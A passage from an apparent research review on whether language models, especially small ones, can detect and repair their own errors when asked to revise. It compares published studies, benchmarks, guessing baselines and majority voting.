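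For the last column, the researchers kept each model's written working and forced the model to finish with one of the option letters. This removed most of the apparent gain, though the 4B and 9B models were still about 5 points more accurate after revision. Some of their repairs may have been real, but the extra request for a letter may also have helped, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

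The share of unreadable answers did not fall steadily as model size increased. In five tests on two far larger models, revision raised scores by up to 27.5 points, but none of the gain came from questions where both the original and revised answers were readable. Examples in the prompt could therefore raise the score of a model of any size just by teaching it where to put its answer.

### Detecting an error

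In *SIEVE*, Kim tested self-checking in six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters. None of them was more accurate on GSM8K, a set of math problems, after a simple self-check. Qwen3.5 4B lost 15.5 points, while Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B had smaller losses that could be due to chance. Some Gemma models scored higher after checking their answers to HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, but those gains could also be due to chance. Kim concludes that the reliability of self-checking is not a simple function of model size.

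A more capable checker did not solve the problem either. Kim also had Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a large commercial model, check the answers. On GSM8K, it at first rejected between 0% and 14.4% of the right answers, depending on which model had written them. It also accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from Gemma models.

The loss of 15.5 points may partly be a format effect. In *The Calibration Floor*, Qwen3.5 4B gained 1.0 point on GSM8K with one set of prompts and lost 6.8 points with an earlier set. Under the earlier prompts, revisions often ran out of space before reaching a final answer, and unreadable answers accounted for 6.5 of the 6.8 points. A large loss after self-checking is therefore weak evidence about error detection unless the study reports how many answers were unreadable.

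#### Do larger models judge better or just change less?

On three benchmarks, the two smallest Qwen3.5 models changed between 4.5% and 19.9% of their readable answers, and their accuracy on those questions fell in five of six tests. The 4B and 9B models changed at most 3.1% on the same benchmarks, so their accuracy could change only slightly. In this family, the larger models seem to avoid losing accuracy mainly by keeping their first answers. The evidence comes from only four models, and an exact test that treats each model as one observation gives p = 1/3, the lowest value possible with two small and two larger models.

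The researchers also looked for a signal that would separate right first answers from wrong ones, such as the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was right. The best signal had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.68 for the 0.8B model and 0.64 to 0.79 for the 2B model, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The 2B model scored higher on all three benchmarks. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of five signals for each test.

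Samanta and colleagues found that error detection did not consistently improve with size across a much wider range of models. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS families, on mathematics, science and common sense. Overall, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and accepted 74.9% of right ones. In the Llama family, larger models raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors, because they flagged fewer answers overall rather than getting better at telling which were wrong.

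In Samanta and colleagues' method, a model that flags an answer as wrong looks for the faulty step and starts again from there. This corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At these rates, the method would lower the accuracy of a model that initially gets more than about 73% of answers right. In further rounds, the models flagged more of the wrong answers still under review but recognised fewer of the right ones.

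As models improve, their ability to recognise right answers may even fall further behind their ability to produce them. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested large models on 86 AIME problems, with eight attempts at each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked out a right one on only 41.9%. According to the paper, this gap widens as models become more capable.

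### Repairing an error once it is pointed out

Size makes a much clearer difference when someone tells the model what to fix. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 marked the answers against each problem's own checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them.

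The models had up to five turns, including the first answer. In one condition they identified what to improve on their own, while in the other each new request listed the criteria that the last answer had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed for two groups of related models. The second group contains reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

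| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no guidance | Fifth turn, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 5.8 | 64.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 22.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 2.6 | 1.6 | 44.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 5.8 | 5.2 | 53.2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 6.2 | 3.7 | 57.6 |

All of these models improved, whatever their size, but only with guidance. The gain from guidance grew with size up to 70 billion parameters in the Llama group and throughout the Qwen group. Other factors also matter, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained considerably more than Llama 3.1 8B.

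Another test shows that much of the difficulty is knowing what to fix. Lee and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the whole checklist, without marking which criteria its answer had failed. Its score after five turns rose from 4.6 to 48.2. They did not report this test for a small model.

These gains overstate what a model could do with an ordinary challenge, because the checklist specifies what a good answer must contain, and guidance that lists only failed criteria is a form of oracle feedback. Still, the results suggest that even if exemplars taught Llama 3.1 8B to find every fault in its answers, it might be unable to fix most of them. The earlier result for the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model also suggests that exemplars have this limit.

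#### Finding the faulty step

After noticing that an answer is wrong, a model may need to find the error before it can fix it. Samanta and colleagues had each model write out its work step by step. When the answer key showed that an answer was wrong, the model named the first faulty step, deleted that step and everything after it, and continued from the remaining steps.

Larger models were generally better at discarding their mistakes before trying again. Each model named the step where it thought the first mistake was, kept the steps before it, and continued from there. The kept steps were all sound in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Smaller models more often named a step that came after the first mistake. If the first mistake is in step 4, for example, a model that names step 6 keeps the mistake and builds on it again. A new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed when the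 kept steps were all sound.

A model could get a perfect score on this measure by always naming step 1, but it would then be solving the whole problem again. Samanta and colleagues checked for this and found that the larger models' choices clustered around the true location of the error. They took the true location from the combined judgment of three Claude models, which all agreed in 68% of cases, so the figures are better for comparing models than as exact rates.

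They also tried passing the model's own comments about the error on to its next attempt. This nearly doubled the gain for the GPT-OSS models, but smaller models had trouble using the comments. Within each family, larger models benefited more. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found a similar difference when models received their own guesses about which step was faulty. The guesses lowered GPT-3.5's repair rate from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three, repaired 8 of its 30 errors with the guesses and 5 without them. (The paper's summary states that the guesses hurt all three models, which its own figures contradict.)

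The rationale in an error-and-revision exemplar typically identifies the faulty step. A small model that copies it may confidently identify the wrong step and leave the real mistake uncorrected.

#### Hints based on the right answer

The hint experiment in *More Yap Less Meaning* gave small models an unusual advantage. After a wrong answer, the model received its own working and the correct answer, then wrote a hint of one to three sentences that would have helped it. It tried the question again with the hint but without its earlier working. The prompt for writing hints included four examples of useful hints.

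Marina Igitkhanian and Erik Arakelyan, who ran the experiment, call it a sufficiency test. They argue that if a model can't work out what went wrong when it has the right answer, it is unlikely to do so without it. Yet the average gain was only the 4.4 points mentioned earlier, even though no right answers could be lost.

They also tested a retry, telling the model only that its answer was wrong and asking for another. This raised accuracy by 2.45 points on average, so the hints themselves seem to have added about 2 points. The comparison is rough because the retry covered only 31 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The retry also asked for only a final answer, while the hint prompt let the model reason first, which may have favoured the hints.

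Half of the total gain from the retry came from a set of yes-or-no questions about sports, where rejecting one answer leaves only the other. On GSM8K, the gain was only 0.15 to 2.65 points.

The argument from sufficiency is weakened by the rule that hints could not state or calculate the answer, because writing a helpful hint under that rule is a different skill from correcting one's own working. A model might be able to fix a wrong multiplication and still write a vague hint such as "consider the total cost". The experiment therefore shows that these models are poor at explaining their errors to themselves, but gives less direct evidence about whether they can correct them.

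### Do weaker models correct themselves better?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports an "accuracy-correction paradox," in which less accurate models correct a larger share of their errors. Three models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, and each was then asked to check and correct its wrong answers. The paper does not compare the models by size, but the result matters for small models because they tend to be less accurate.

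| Model | First accuracy | Wrong answers | Repaired | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 | 29.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 | 26.8% |

GPT-3.5 made 45 repairs and DeepSeek made 5, mostly because GPT-3.5 had far more errors to repair. On 500 problems, those repairs are worth 9 points of accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 1 point for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had repaired its errors at GPT-3.5's rate, it would have made 8 repairs, worth 1.6 points. So the number of errors accounts for about 7.4 points of the 8-point difference, and the repair rates account for the rest.

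The difference in rates could be due to chance. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and by a standard test, a gap this large would appear about 24% of the time if the true rates were equal. The pattern also doesn't hold among the small models that Yang and colleagues tested on GSM8K. Mistral 7B had the lowest accuracy on first answers but a much lower repair rate than Llama 3 8B.

The paper's explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors. It classifies 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. However, the models classified their own errors, and the DeepSeek percentages (44%, 33% and 22%) can't come from all 30 of its errors, though they would fit a sample of nine.

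#### A difference without any checking

Weaker models could have higher repair rates even if no model checked its work. Suppose a weaker model always solves 40 out of 100 problems and has a 50% chance on each of the other 60. It would get about 70 right. If it solved them all again from scratch, it would repair about 15 of its 30 errors, a rate of 50%. Now suppose a stronger model always solves 90 of the problems and has a 10% chance on each of the other 10. It would get about 91 right, and a second attempt would repair about 0.9 of its 9 errors, a rate of 10%.

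The stronger model has the lower rate because its remaining errors are on problems it almost never solves. Neither model gains accuracy on average, as with any plain retry. The paper's experiment could not have shown this, because the models revised only their wrong answers and there was no retry control.

Its detection figures fit this account. Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 10.1% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected 29.1%, so many of its corrections probably came from solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 labelled 81.5% as wrong and corrected a slightly smaller share than Haiku did. The 81.5% may not mean that GPT-3.5 can tell wrong answers from right ones, because the models judged only wrong answers, and a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

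The effect of revision also depends on how many of a model's first answers are right. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, compared the first and revised answers of five models that were not using extended thinking. Revision improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to lose and more errors to fix. A small model is in a similar position on an ordinary benchmark, because it gets fewer answers right than a larger model would.

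A fair test of size would give each model problems on which its first accuracy is about the same, say 60%, so larger models would get harder problems. Each model would then have about the same number of errors to fix and correct answers to lose. The problems would still differ in difficulty, but comparing each model's revisions with its own retries would help to account for that.

### Is it size or training?

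Larger models have usually also had more and better training, so an apparent effect of size may come from training. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* illustrates the difficulty. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then inserted an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or a multiplication to a division, and the original model continued from there. To succeed, it had to detect and correct the error. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

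| Model | No planted error | Planted error | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 77.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 78.7 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 7.1 |

The paper gives the average drop as 78.1% for models under 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones, excluding R1. Both figures are in percentage points, and they seem to come from different benchmarks. The first matches the GSM8K results in the table, while the second matches the results for GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with altered details. On GSM8K, the larger models' average drop is 45.1 points.

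That average also includes QwQ, a reasoning model. QwQ recovered more often than two models with over twice as many parameters, so its training mattered more than their size. Recovery hardly changed across the three smallest models, which range from 7 to 27 billion parameters. The study did not compare different sizes from one family, and it planted an error every time, so it did not measure how often models change correct answers to wrong ones.

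QwQ's accuracy fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when it continued a solution that another model had started. The researchers suggest that its training tied checking to its own writing style. If so, few-shot examples in a different style might make such a model check less, although nobody has tested this directly.

#### The same model at different stages of training

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, separates the effect of training from that of size more directly. It tested 40 versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, before any instruction tuning. The researchers put faulty reasoning in the prompt, added "Wait," and had the model continue.

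They measured training by the amount of computation, C, estimated as

$$C = 6nt$$

where n is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. By this measure, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens has received as much training computation as a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 875 billion tokens.

Recovery from the planted errors improved as training continued, so the ability can grow while the number of parameters stays fixed. Across six sets of tasks, the average correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training compute was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. A 7-billion-parameter model already showed some of this ability after training on only 198 billion tokens. Size seems to help too, since Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters recovered more often as they got larger.

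The researchers also worked out why "Wait" helped more in later versions. They compared it with adding nothing and with adding "Wait, I made a mistake". Let e be the share of replies after "Wait" that explicitly point out an error. Accuracy after "Wait" was then close to

$$A_{\text{wait}} = e\,A_{\text{mistake}} + (1-e)\,A_{\text{none}}$$

where A with the label "mistake" is the accuracy after the full admission, and A with the label "none" is the share of problems solved without any added words and without mentioning an error. With made-up values of 60% and 20% for these, a model that points out an error 10% of the time would score 24%, and one that does so half the time would score 40%. More training raised e, so "Wait" increasingly had the same effect as telling the model that there was a mistake. As in Tsui's tests, there was a mistake every time, so the break rate is unknown.

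As training went on, the models became more likely to write that they had made a mistake, without a matching improvement in fixing their own errors. On GSM8K, training correlated at 0.75 with how often a model pointed out its error, but at only 0.26 with how often it reached the right answer. On a set of trivia questions, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.09. With planted errors on GSM8K, both correlations were higher, at 0.84.

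Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the problems. To compare versions fairly, they kept only questions that every tested version of a given size had got wrong. The remaining 68 to 140 GSM8K problems per size were unusually hard for the model, so few repairs were likely. Even so, reflective wording can become more common much faster than repairs do, so it can be a misleading way to judge larger or better-trained models.

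Later training can also change the effect at a fixed model size. A cue to reconsider made Qwen2.5 7B more accurate but Llama 3.1 8B less accurate, although the two are nearly the same size. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B only to judge its own answers. On every benchmark in the study, it then solved more problems than a copy trained to solve them. A small model's poor judgment of its own work is therefore at least partly a result of its training, and the effect of a few exemplars in a prompt depends on the ability the model has after that training.

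## Why do results differ between benchmarks?

Reviewing its answers can raise a small model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another. Much of the difference comes from how many wrong answers a question allows, how accurate the first answers are, how easily the model can check them, and whether the score depends on format.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested self-correction methods on seven benchmarks. For two small instruction-tuned models, the table gives the accuracy of the first answers in percent and the change after self-correction in percentage points. With RCI, the model looks for problems in its answer and then revises it. With CoVe (Chain-of-Verification), the model writes questions to check its answer, answers them, and then revises.

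| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, first | RCI | CoVe | Qwen2.5 7B, first | RCI | CoVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 75.8 | −15.7 | −8.4 | 74.1 | −7.8 | −0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.2 | −0.9 | −10.6 | 74.8 | −8.1 | −16.4 |
| AQuA | 53.9 | +3.0 | −3.2 | 47.5 | +7.7 | +10.5 |
| GSM8K | 81.6 | −9.9 | −1.0 | 90.2 | +4.1 | +1.1 |
| MATH | 74.4 | +11.4 | +9.5 | 74.3 | −3.3 | +11.3 |
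| GPQA | 9.7 | +11.8 | +5.6 | 7.5 | +7.1 | +28.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 73.4 | −6.5 | −10.2 | 79.1 | −21.1 | +6.2 |

Llama's starting scores were between 74% and 76% on HotpotQA, CommonsenseQA and MATH, so it had about the same share of right answers to lose on each. Both methods raised its score on MATH and lowered it on the other two. The figures are rough because the tests used only about 100 questions from each benchmark, and some of the starting scores look odd. Llama's 74% on MATH is one example, since d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured 40% for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 before further training.

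Tie and colleagues also tested CRITIC, whose prompts do contain error-and-revision exemplars. One exemplar contains a faulty Python program for a word problem, a question about what is wrong with it, an explanation of the error and a better program. On GSM8K, CRITIC lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 81.6% to 69.1% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 90.2% to 74.4%, but raised Llama 3.1 70B's from 90.6% to 95.2%. The exemplars may not have caused the small models' losses, because CRITIC also requires solutions in Python, and these models may be worse at writing programs than ordinary solutions.

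### How far does guessing get?

The earlier formula for a model that changes a share m of its answers, whether or not they are right, also covers guessing. If each question has K possible answers and the model picks a new one at random, a wrong answer that changes becomes right with probability 1/(K − 1). With A for the first accuracy and A₂ for the second, as before,

$$A_2 - A = m\left[\frac{1-A}{K-1} - A\right] = \frac{m\,(1-KA)}{K-1}$$

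Accuracy rises only if A is below 1/K, the expected score from guessing. The table shows what happens if the model changes every answer.

| Possible answers | Accuracy rises only if it starts below | Result from a start of 40% | Result from a start of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.03% |

The last row represents open-ended arithmetic, where the answer could be any of a great many numbers. Random switching almost never helps there, so a repair is a sign that the model did some useful work, even if it only solved the problem again. On a yes-or-no test, every wrong answer that changes becomes right, so a 30% repair rate means only that the model changed 30% of its wrong answers. It isn't comparable with a 30% repair rate on GSM8K.

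When models switch answers, they rarely pick among the other options with equal probability. If a model has narrowed four options down to two and the right one is always among them, it behaves as if the question had two options. If the model strongly favors one wrong option, switching can do worse than the formula predicts.

The yes-or-no questions of BoolQ fit the arithmetic well. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* tested 29 open models, including 13 small ones on BoolQ. These 13 began with 78% to 88% of their answers right, far above the 50% line, and 12 of them lost accuracy after revising, by up to 9.5 points. The study also compared five revision instructions on 11 models. Average accuracy fell with all five, and it fell least with a neutral request to double-check. When instructions pushed harder for a change, the additional revisions turned more right answers wrong than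 wrong answers right.

On GPQA, by contrast, both models in Tie and colleagues' study started below 10%. If the questions had the usual four options, random switching would have taken Llama to 30.1% and Qwen to 30.8%. Only one of the four results, Qwen's with CoVe, was higher than the figure for its model. Guessing should give about 25% on the first attempt, so many first answers were probably in a form that the scoring missed. The large gains on GPQA are therefore weak evidence that self-correction works well on hard questions.

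#### Guessing with the answer key

Guessing does even better when the answer key shows which answers to change. Huang and colleagues calculated this for CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. If a program picks at random from the four remaining options for each question that GPT-3.5 got wrong, the expected score rises from 75.8% to 81.9%. A second round, with three options left, raises it to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 itself reached with the key. GPT-4 went from 82.0% to 85.5% with the key, while guessing would have reached 91.0%.

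Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA fell to 38.1%, the score it would have got by changing 54% of its answers at random. Huang and colleagues point out that the benchmark's wrong options often seem relevant to the question, so a model told to find problems with its answer can easily switch to another option.

The benchmark explains only part of the collapse. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* used more even-handed prompts and found that GPT-3.5 lost at most 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA, and none at a temperature of zero. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but the gap between their results suggests that the wording of the prompt can matter more than the benchmark.

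### Are low first scores a reason to revise?

In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) made an early attempt to explain the differences between benchmarks. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write four separate answers to each question, criticise each one, and then write a final answer with all four answers and critiques in view. As a control, it also wrote a final answer from the four answers without the critiques.

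| Benchmark and measure | One answer | Four answers, no critiques | Four answers with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, similarity to reference answers | 66.8 | 60.7 | 72.8 |
| HotpotQA, accuracy judged by people | 80.3 | 80.8 | 76.2 |

The critiques helped on TruthfulQA, whose questions are about common misconceptions, and hurt on HotpotQA. The control shows that extra answers alone don't explain either effect. Li and colleagues then looked for the reason in the HotpotQA results, using the share of the model's candidate answers that were right and people's ratings of each question's difficulty. They treated the share of right answers as a sign of how reliable the model's first answers were.

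They used ten candidate answers per question, including some that the model had given to slightly altered questions, to get enough wrong answers at each level of difficulty. Reflection helped only when the share of right candidates was below about 20% for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones. They suggest that reflection helped on TruthfulQA because the model's first answers were less often good, and perhaps because the questions were harder.

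Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because the final answer can't be worse than the candidates if all ten are wrong, or better if all ten are right. Critiques also changed how the model chose between candidates. Without them, it usually gave the majority answer. With them, it did so less often, which helps when most candidates are wrong and hurts when most are right. Li and colleagues therefore recommend sampling several answers first and reflecting only if those answers differ. Their tests with Llama 2 and Mixtral, both open models, gave similar results.

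A low first score doesn't guarantee that a cue to reconsider will help much. The cue that helped d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's smallest model on MATH-500 helped it less on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. At the end of its training, the model solved 35% of the mathematics problems, 10% of the crossword clues and 0.01% of the Rush Hour puzzles. It made the most errors on the puzzles but had almost no ability to fix them.

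### Can the model check the answer?

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In the pencil problem from the first section, a model can check the answer 18 without solving the problem again, by adding the 30 pencils the teachers handed out and comparing the total with the 48 the school bought. With a trivia question, it can do little but try to recall the fact again, and whatever caused the first mistake may well cause it again.

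*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, the June 2026 study of five large models, tested this idea with Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem has a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", and the solver must set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. A solution can be very hard to find when there are many variables, but checking one takes only one pass through the list. The study also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. The repair and break rates below are calculated from its published results for the four models tested on every benchmark.

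| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT repair rate | SAT break rate | HLE accuracy | HLE repair rate | HLE break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 50% | 6% | 9.5 → 12.5 | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 74% | 0% | 11.0 → 13.5 | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 68% | 0.5% | 13.5 → 20.0 | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 58% | 0.7% | 16.5 → 23.5 | 19% | 52% |

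Scores rose on both benchmarks, but on HLE the models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones and gained only because they had so few right answers to lose. On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 42 answers and kept all 177 that were already right. A fresh attempt at every problem would very likely have got some of those 177 wrong, so SAT is one of the clearest cases of intrinsic self-correction so far, even without a retry control. The size of the gain is less certain because the revision prompt told the model to go through the conditions one by one, while the first prompt only asked it to analyse the formula.

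The researchers also looked for the same pattern within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks. Two language models rated how easy each task's answers are to check and how much reasoning the task takes. Average gains were higher on tasks that were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match) and on tasks that took more reasoning (0.54). The accuracy of the first answers had almost no relation to the gain (0.05).

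| Task | Ease of checking (1–100) | Reasoning needed (1–100) | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic grids) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Time arithmetic | 66 | 60 | +12.7 |
| Word sorting | 74 | 46 | +7.9 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 83 | 66 | +3.1 |
| Sports questions | 17 | 33 | −2.5 |
| Film recommendations | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

Gains were only loosely related to ease of checking. Zebra puzzles had the largest gain despite a middling score for ease of checking, while the gain on Dyck languages, which had the highest score, was small. The correlation with reasoning may come partly from the prompts, since only the later ones asked for reasoning on the open-answer tasks.

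No small models were tested, so it isn't clear whether one could keep track of its position while checking a long SAT formula. Results may also differ little between benchmarks that involve similar skills. When *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* inserted errors into mathematical reasoning, models recovered about as well on GSM-Symbolic and MATH-500 as on GSM8K.

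### Writing an answer or choosing one

The same benchmark question can be open-ended or multiple-choice. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, from November 2025, compared the two formats on six models. Five were small, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the sixth was Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions came from DisambiguationQA, a benchmark on what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and TinyTruthfulQA, a small subset of TruthfulQA. The models reviewed their previous answers for up to five rounds, with no examples in the prompt.

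When the models wrote their own answers, they changed them often. Many of the early changes corrected wrong answers, but changes from right to wrong became more common in later rounds, and accuracy soon levelled off or fell. On multiple-choice questions, the models changed few of their answers, right or wrong, and accuracy rose slowly if at all.

Whether models scored higher on multiple choice or written answers depended on the dataset. On DisambiguationQA, the best models reached about 50% on multiple choice but stayed below 20% on written answers. On TinyTruthfulQA, scores were 50% to 80% on multiple choice and 60% to 90% on written answers.

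The paper attributes the stability of multiple choice to "logit inertia", meaning that an option that starts with a low probability rarely becomes the most probable one. It attributes the late breaks in written answers to semantic drift, in which each rewrite moves a little further from the question. Scoring could also account for some of the difference. A program compared the chosen options with the answer key, but language models judged the written answers. If a judge accepted one wording of an answer and rejected another, the change would look like a repair or a break even though the meaning had stayed the same.

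The prompts probably explain why these choices stayed stable while GPT-3.5 collapsed on CommonsenseQA. The model with stable choices was asked to review its responses, whereas GPT-3.5 was asked to find problems with its answer. A list of options makes switching easy, but a model may not switch unless the prompt pushes it to. Error-and-revision exemplars could push it in the same way, and the guessing arithmetic would then apply unless the model could tell which of its choices were wrong.

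### Scores that reward format or a common answer

The way a benchmark marks answers can change the apparent size of an effect. In Li and colleagues' study, reflection lowered ChatGPT's HotpotQA score by 4.1 points when people judged the answers, but by 13.5 points under exact match, which requires the same words as the reference answer. Reflection evidently changed the wording of many answers that were still right.

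In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Tie and colleagues measured a first-answer accuracy of 81.6% for the same model, so the prompt that produced 17.4% must have been much less effective, perhaps because it left little room to work through the problem. With the same rates of correction and error, a model that started at 81.6% would fall to about 72%.

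Results also depend on the rule for reading revisions. In the same study, Qwen2.5 32B had to write KEEP or CHANGE before its answer on GSM8K. For 664 of the 1,319 problems, it attempted a change that the program couldn't use, so the program kept the first answer. This gave a second accuracy of 37.1%, whereas scoring the new answers directly would have given 0%.

Some benchmarks also have the same correct answer for most questions. Corr2Cause tests whether models can tell if a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B all started at exactly 84.77%, which suggests that they gave the same answer, presumably "no", to almost every question. No model scored much higher, before or after revision.

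A model can therefore gain on Corr2Cause by answering "no" more often. A version of Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output improved from 66.6% to 77.8%, with a repair rate of 40% and a break rate of only 3%. Its final score is still below what always answering "no" would probably get, so the gain may not come from careful checking. The revision prompt also told models to correct an answer that the premises did not justify, which would tend to favour "no". An experimenter can detect this bias by reporting accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and for those where it is "no".

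### What to expect from each type of benchmark

The table gives the likely effect of asking a small instruction-tuned model to review its answer. Most of the evidence comes from prompts without examples, and the main exception is the classification results in *Corrective In-Context Learning*. The strength ratings refer to the direction of the effect because its size depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

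| Benchmark type | Expected effect | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | Small gain or loss, depending on the model. A large gain may mean that the first prompt was weak. | Yang and colleagues' five small models changed by −1.2 to +7.1 points. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, 7 of 14 small models gained and 6 lost. | Moderate that there is no general gain |
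| Multiple-choice knowledge | Loss if the prompt asks for faults and first accuracy is well above guessing. Little change with a neutral prompt. | Both small models lost on CommonsenseQA in Tie and colleagues' tests. Models rarely changed their choices in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*. | Moderate |
| Multi-step questions | Loss more likely than gain | ChatGPT lost 4 points on HotpotQA in Li and colleagues' study, and both small models lost in Tie and colleagues' tests. | Weak to moderate, because the studies are old or small |
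| Classification, including yes-or-no questions | Loss, which can be severe if every exemplar shows a correction | On BoolQ, 12 of 13 small models lost accuracy in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*. Corrected labels did harm in *Corrective In-Context Learning*. | Fairly strong, though the second study seems to have used base models |
| Code, without running it | Unclear | Three of four results for small models were losses in Tie and colleagues' tests. Kim's gains on HumanEval could be due to chance. | Weak |

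## When do voting, verifiers or training work better?

Majority voting is probably a better use of a few extra calls than a revision prompt when a question has one short answer and the model usually gets it right. An accurate outside verifier helps more on problems the model usually gets wrong. Training can make a model keep its right answers when it revises, which prompts rarely do. Nobody seems to have compared any of these with error-and-revision exemplars on the same small model, so most of the comparisons here use revision prompts without exemplars.

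### Voting over several answers

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and a program takes the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the rule as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

where yᵢ is the answer from attempt i, and the sum counts how many of the N attempts gave the answer y. In the guide's example, a vote over 40 attempts raised the GSM8K score of PaLM 540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

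Voting compares well with revision when both use the same number of calls. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 used three calls per question and scored 82.5% on GSM8K with voting and 75.1% with one round of self-correction. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) cites this study as a reason to compare its own self-correction method with voting.

A vote strengthens whatever tendency the model already has on a question. The table assumes a question with two possible answers and independent attempts.

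| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that a vote over five is right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

When a question has many possible answers, voting can pick the right one even if most of the model's attempts are wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. A large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer. But if the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of attempts, which can only be true for questions where the right answer is the most common one.

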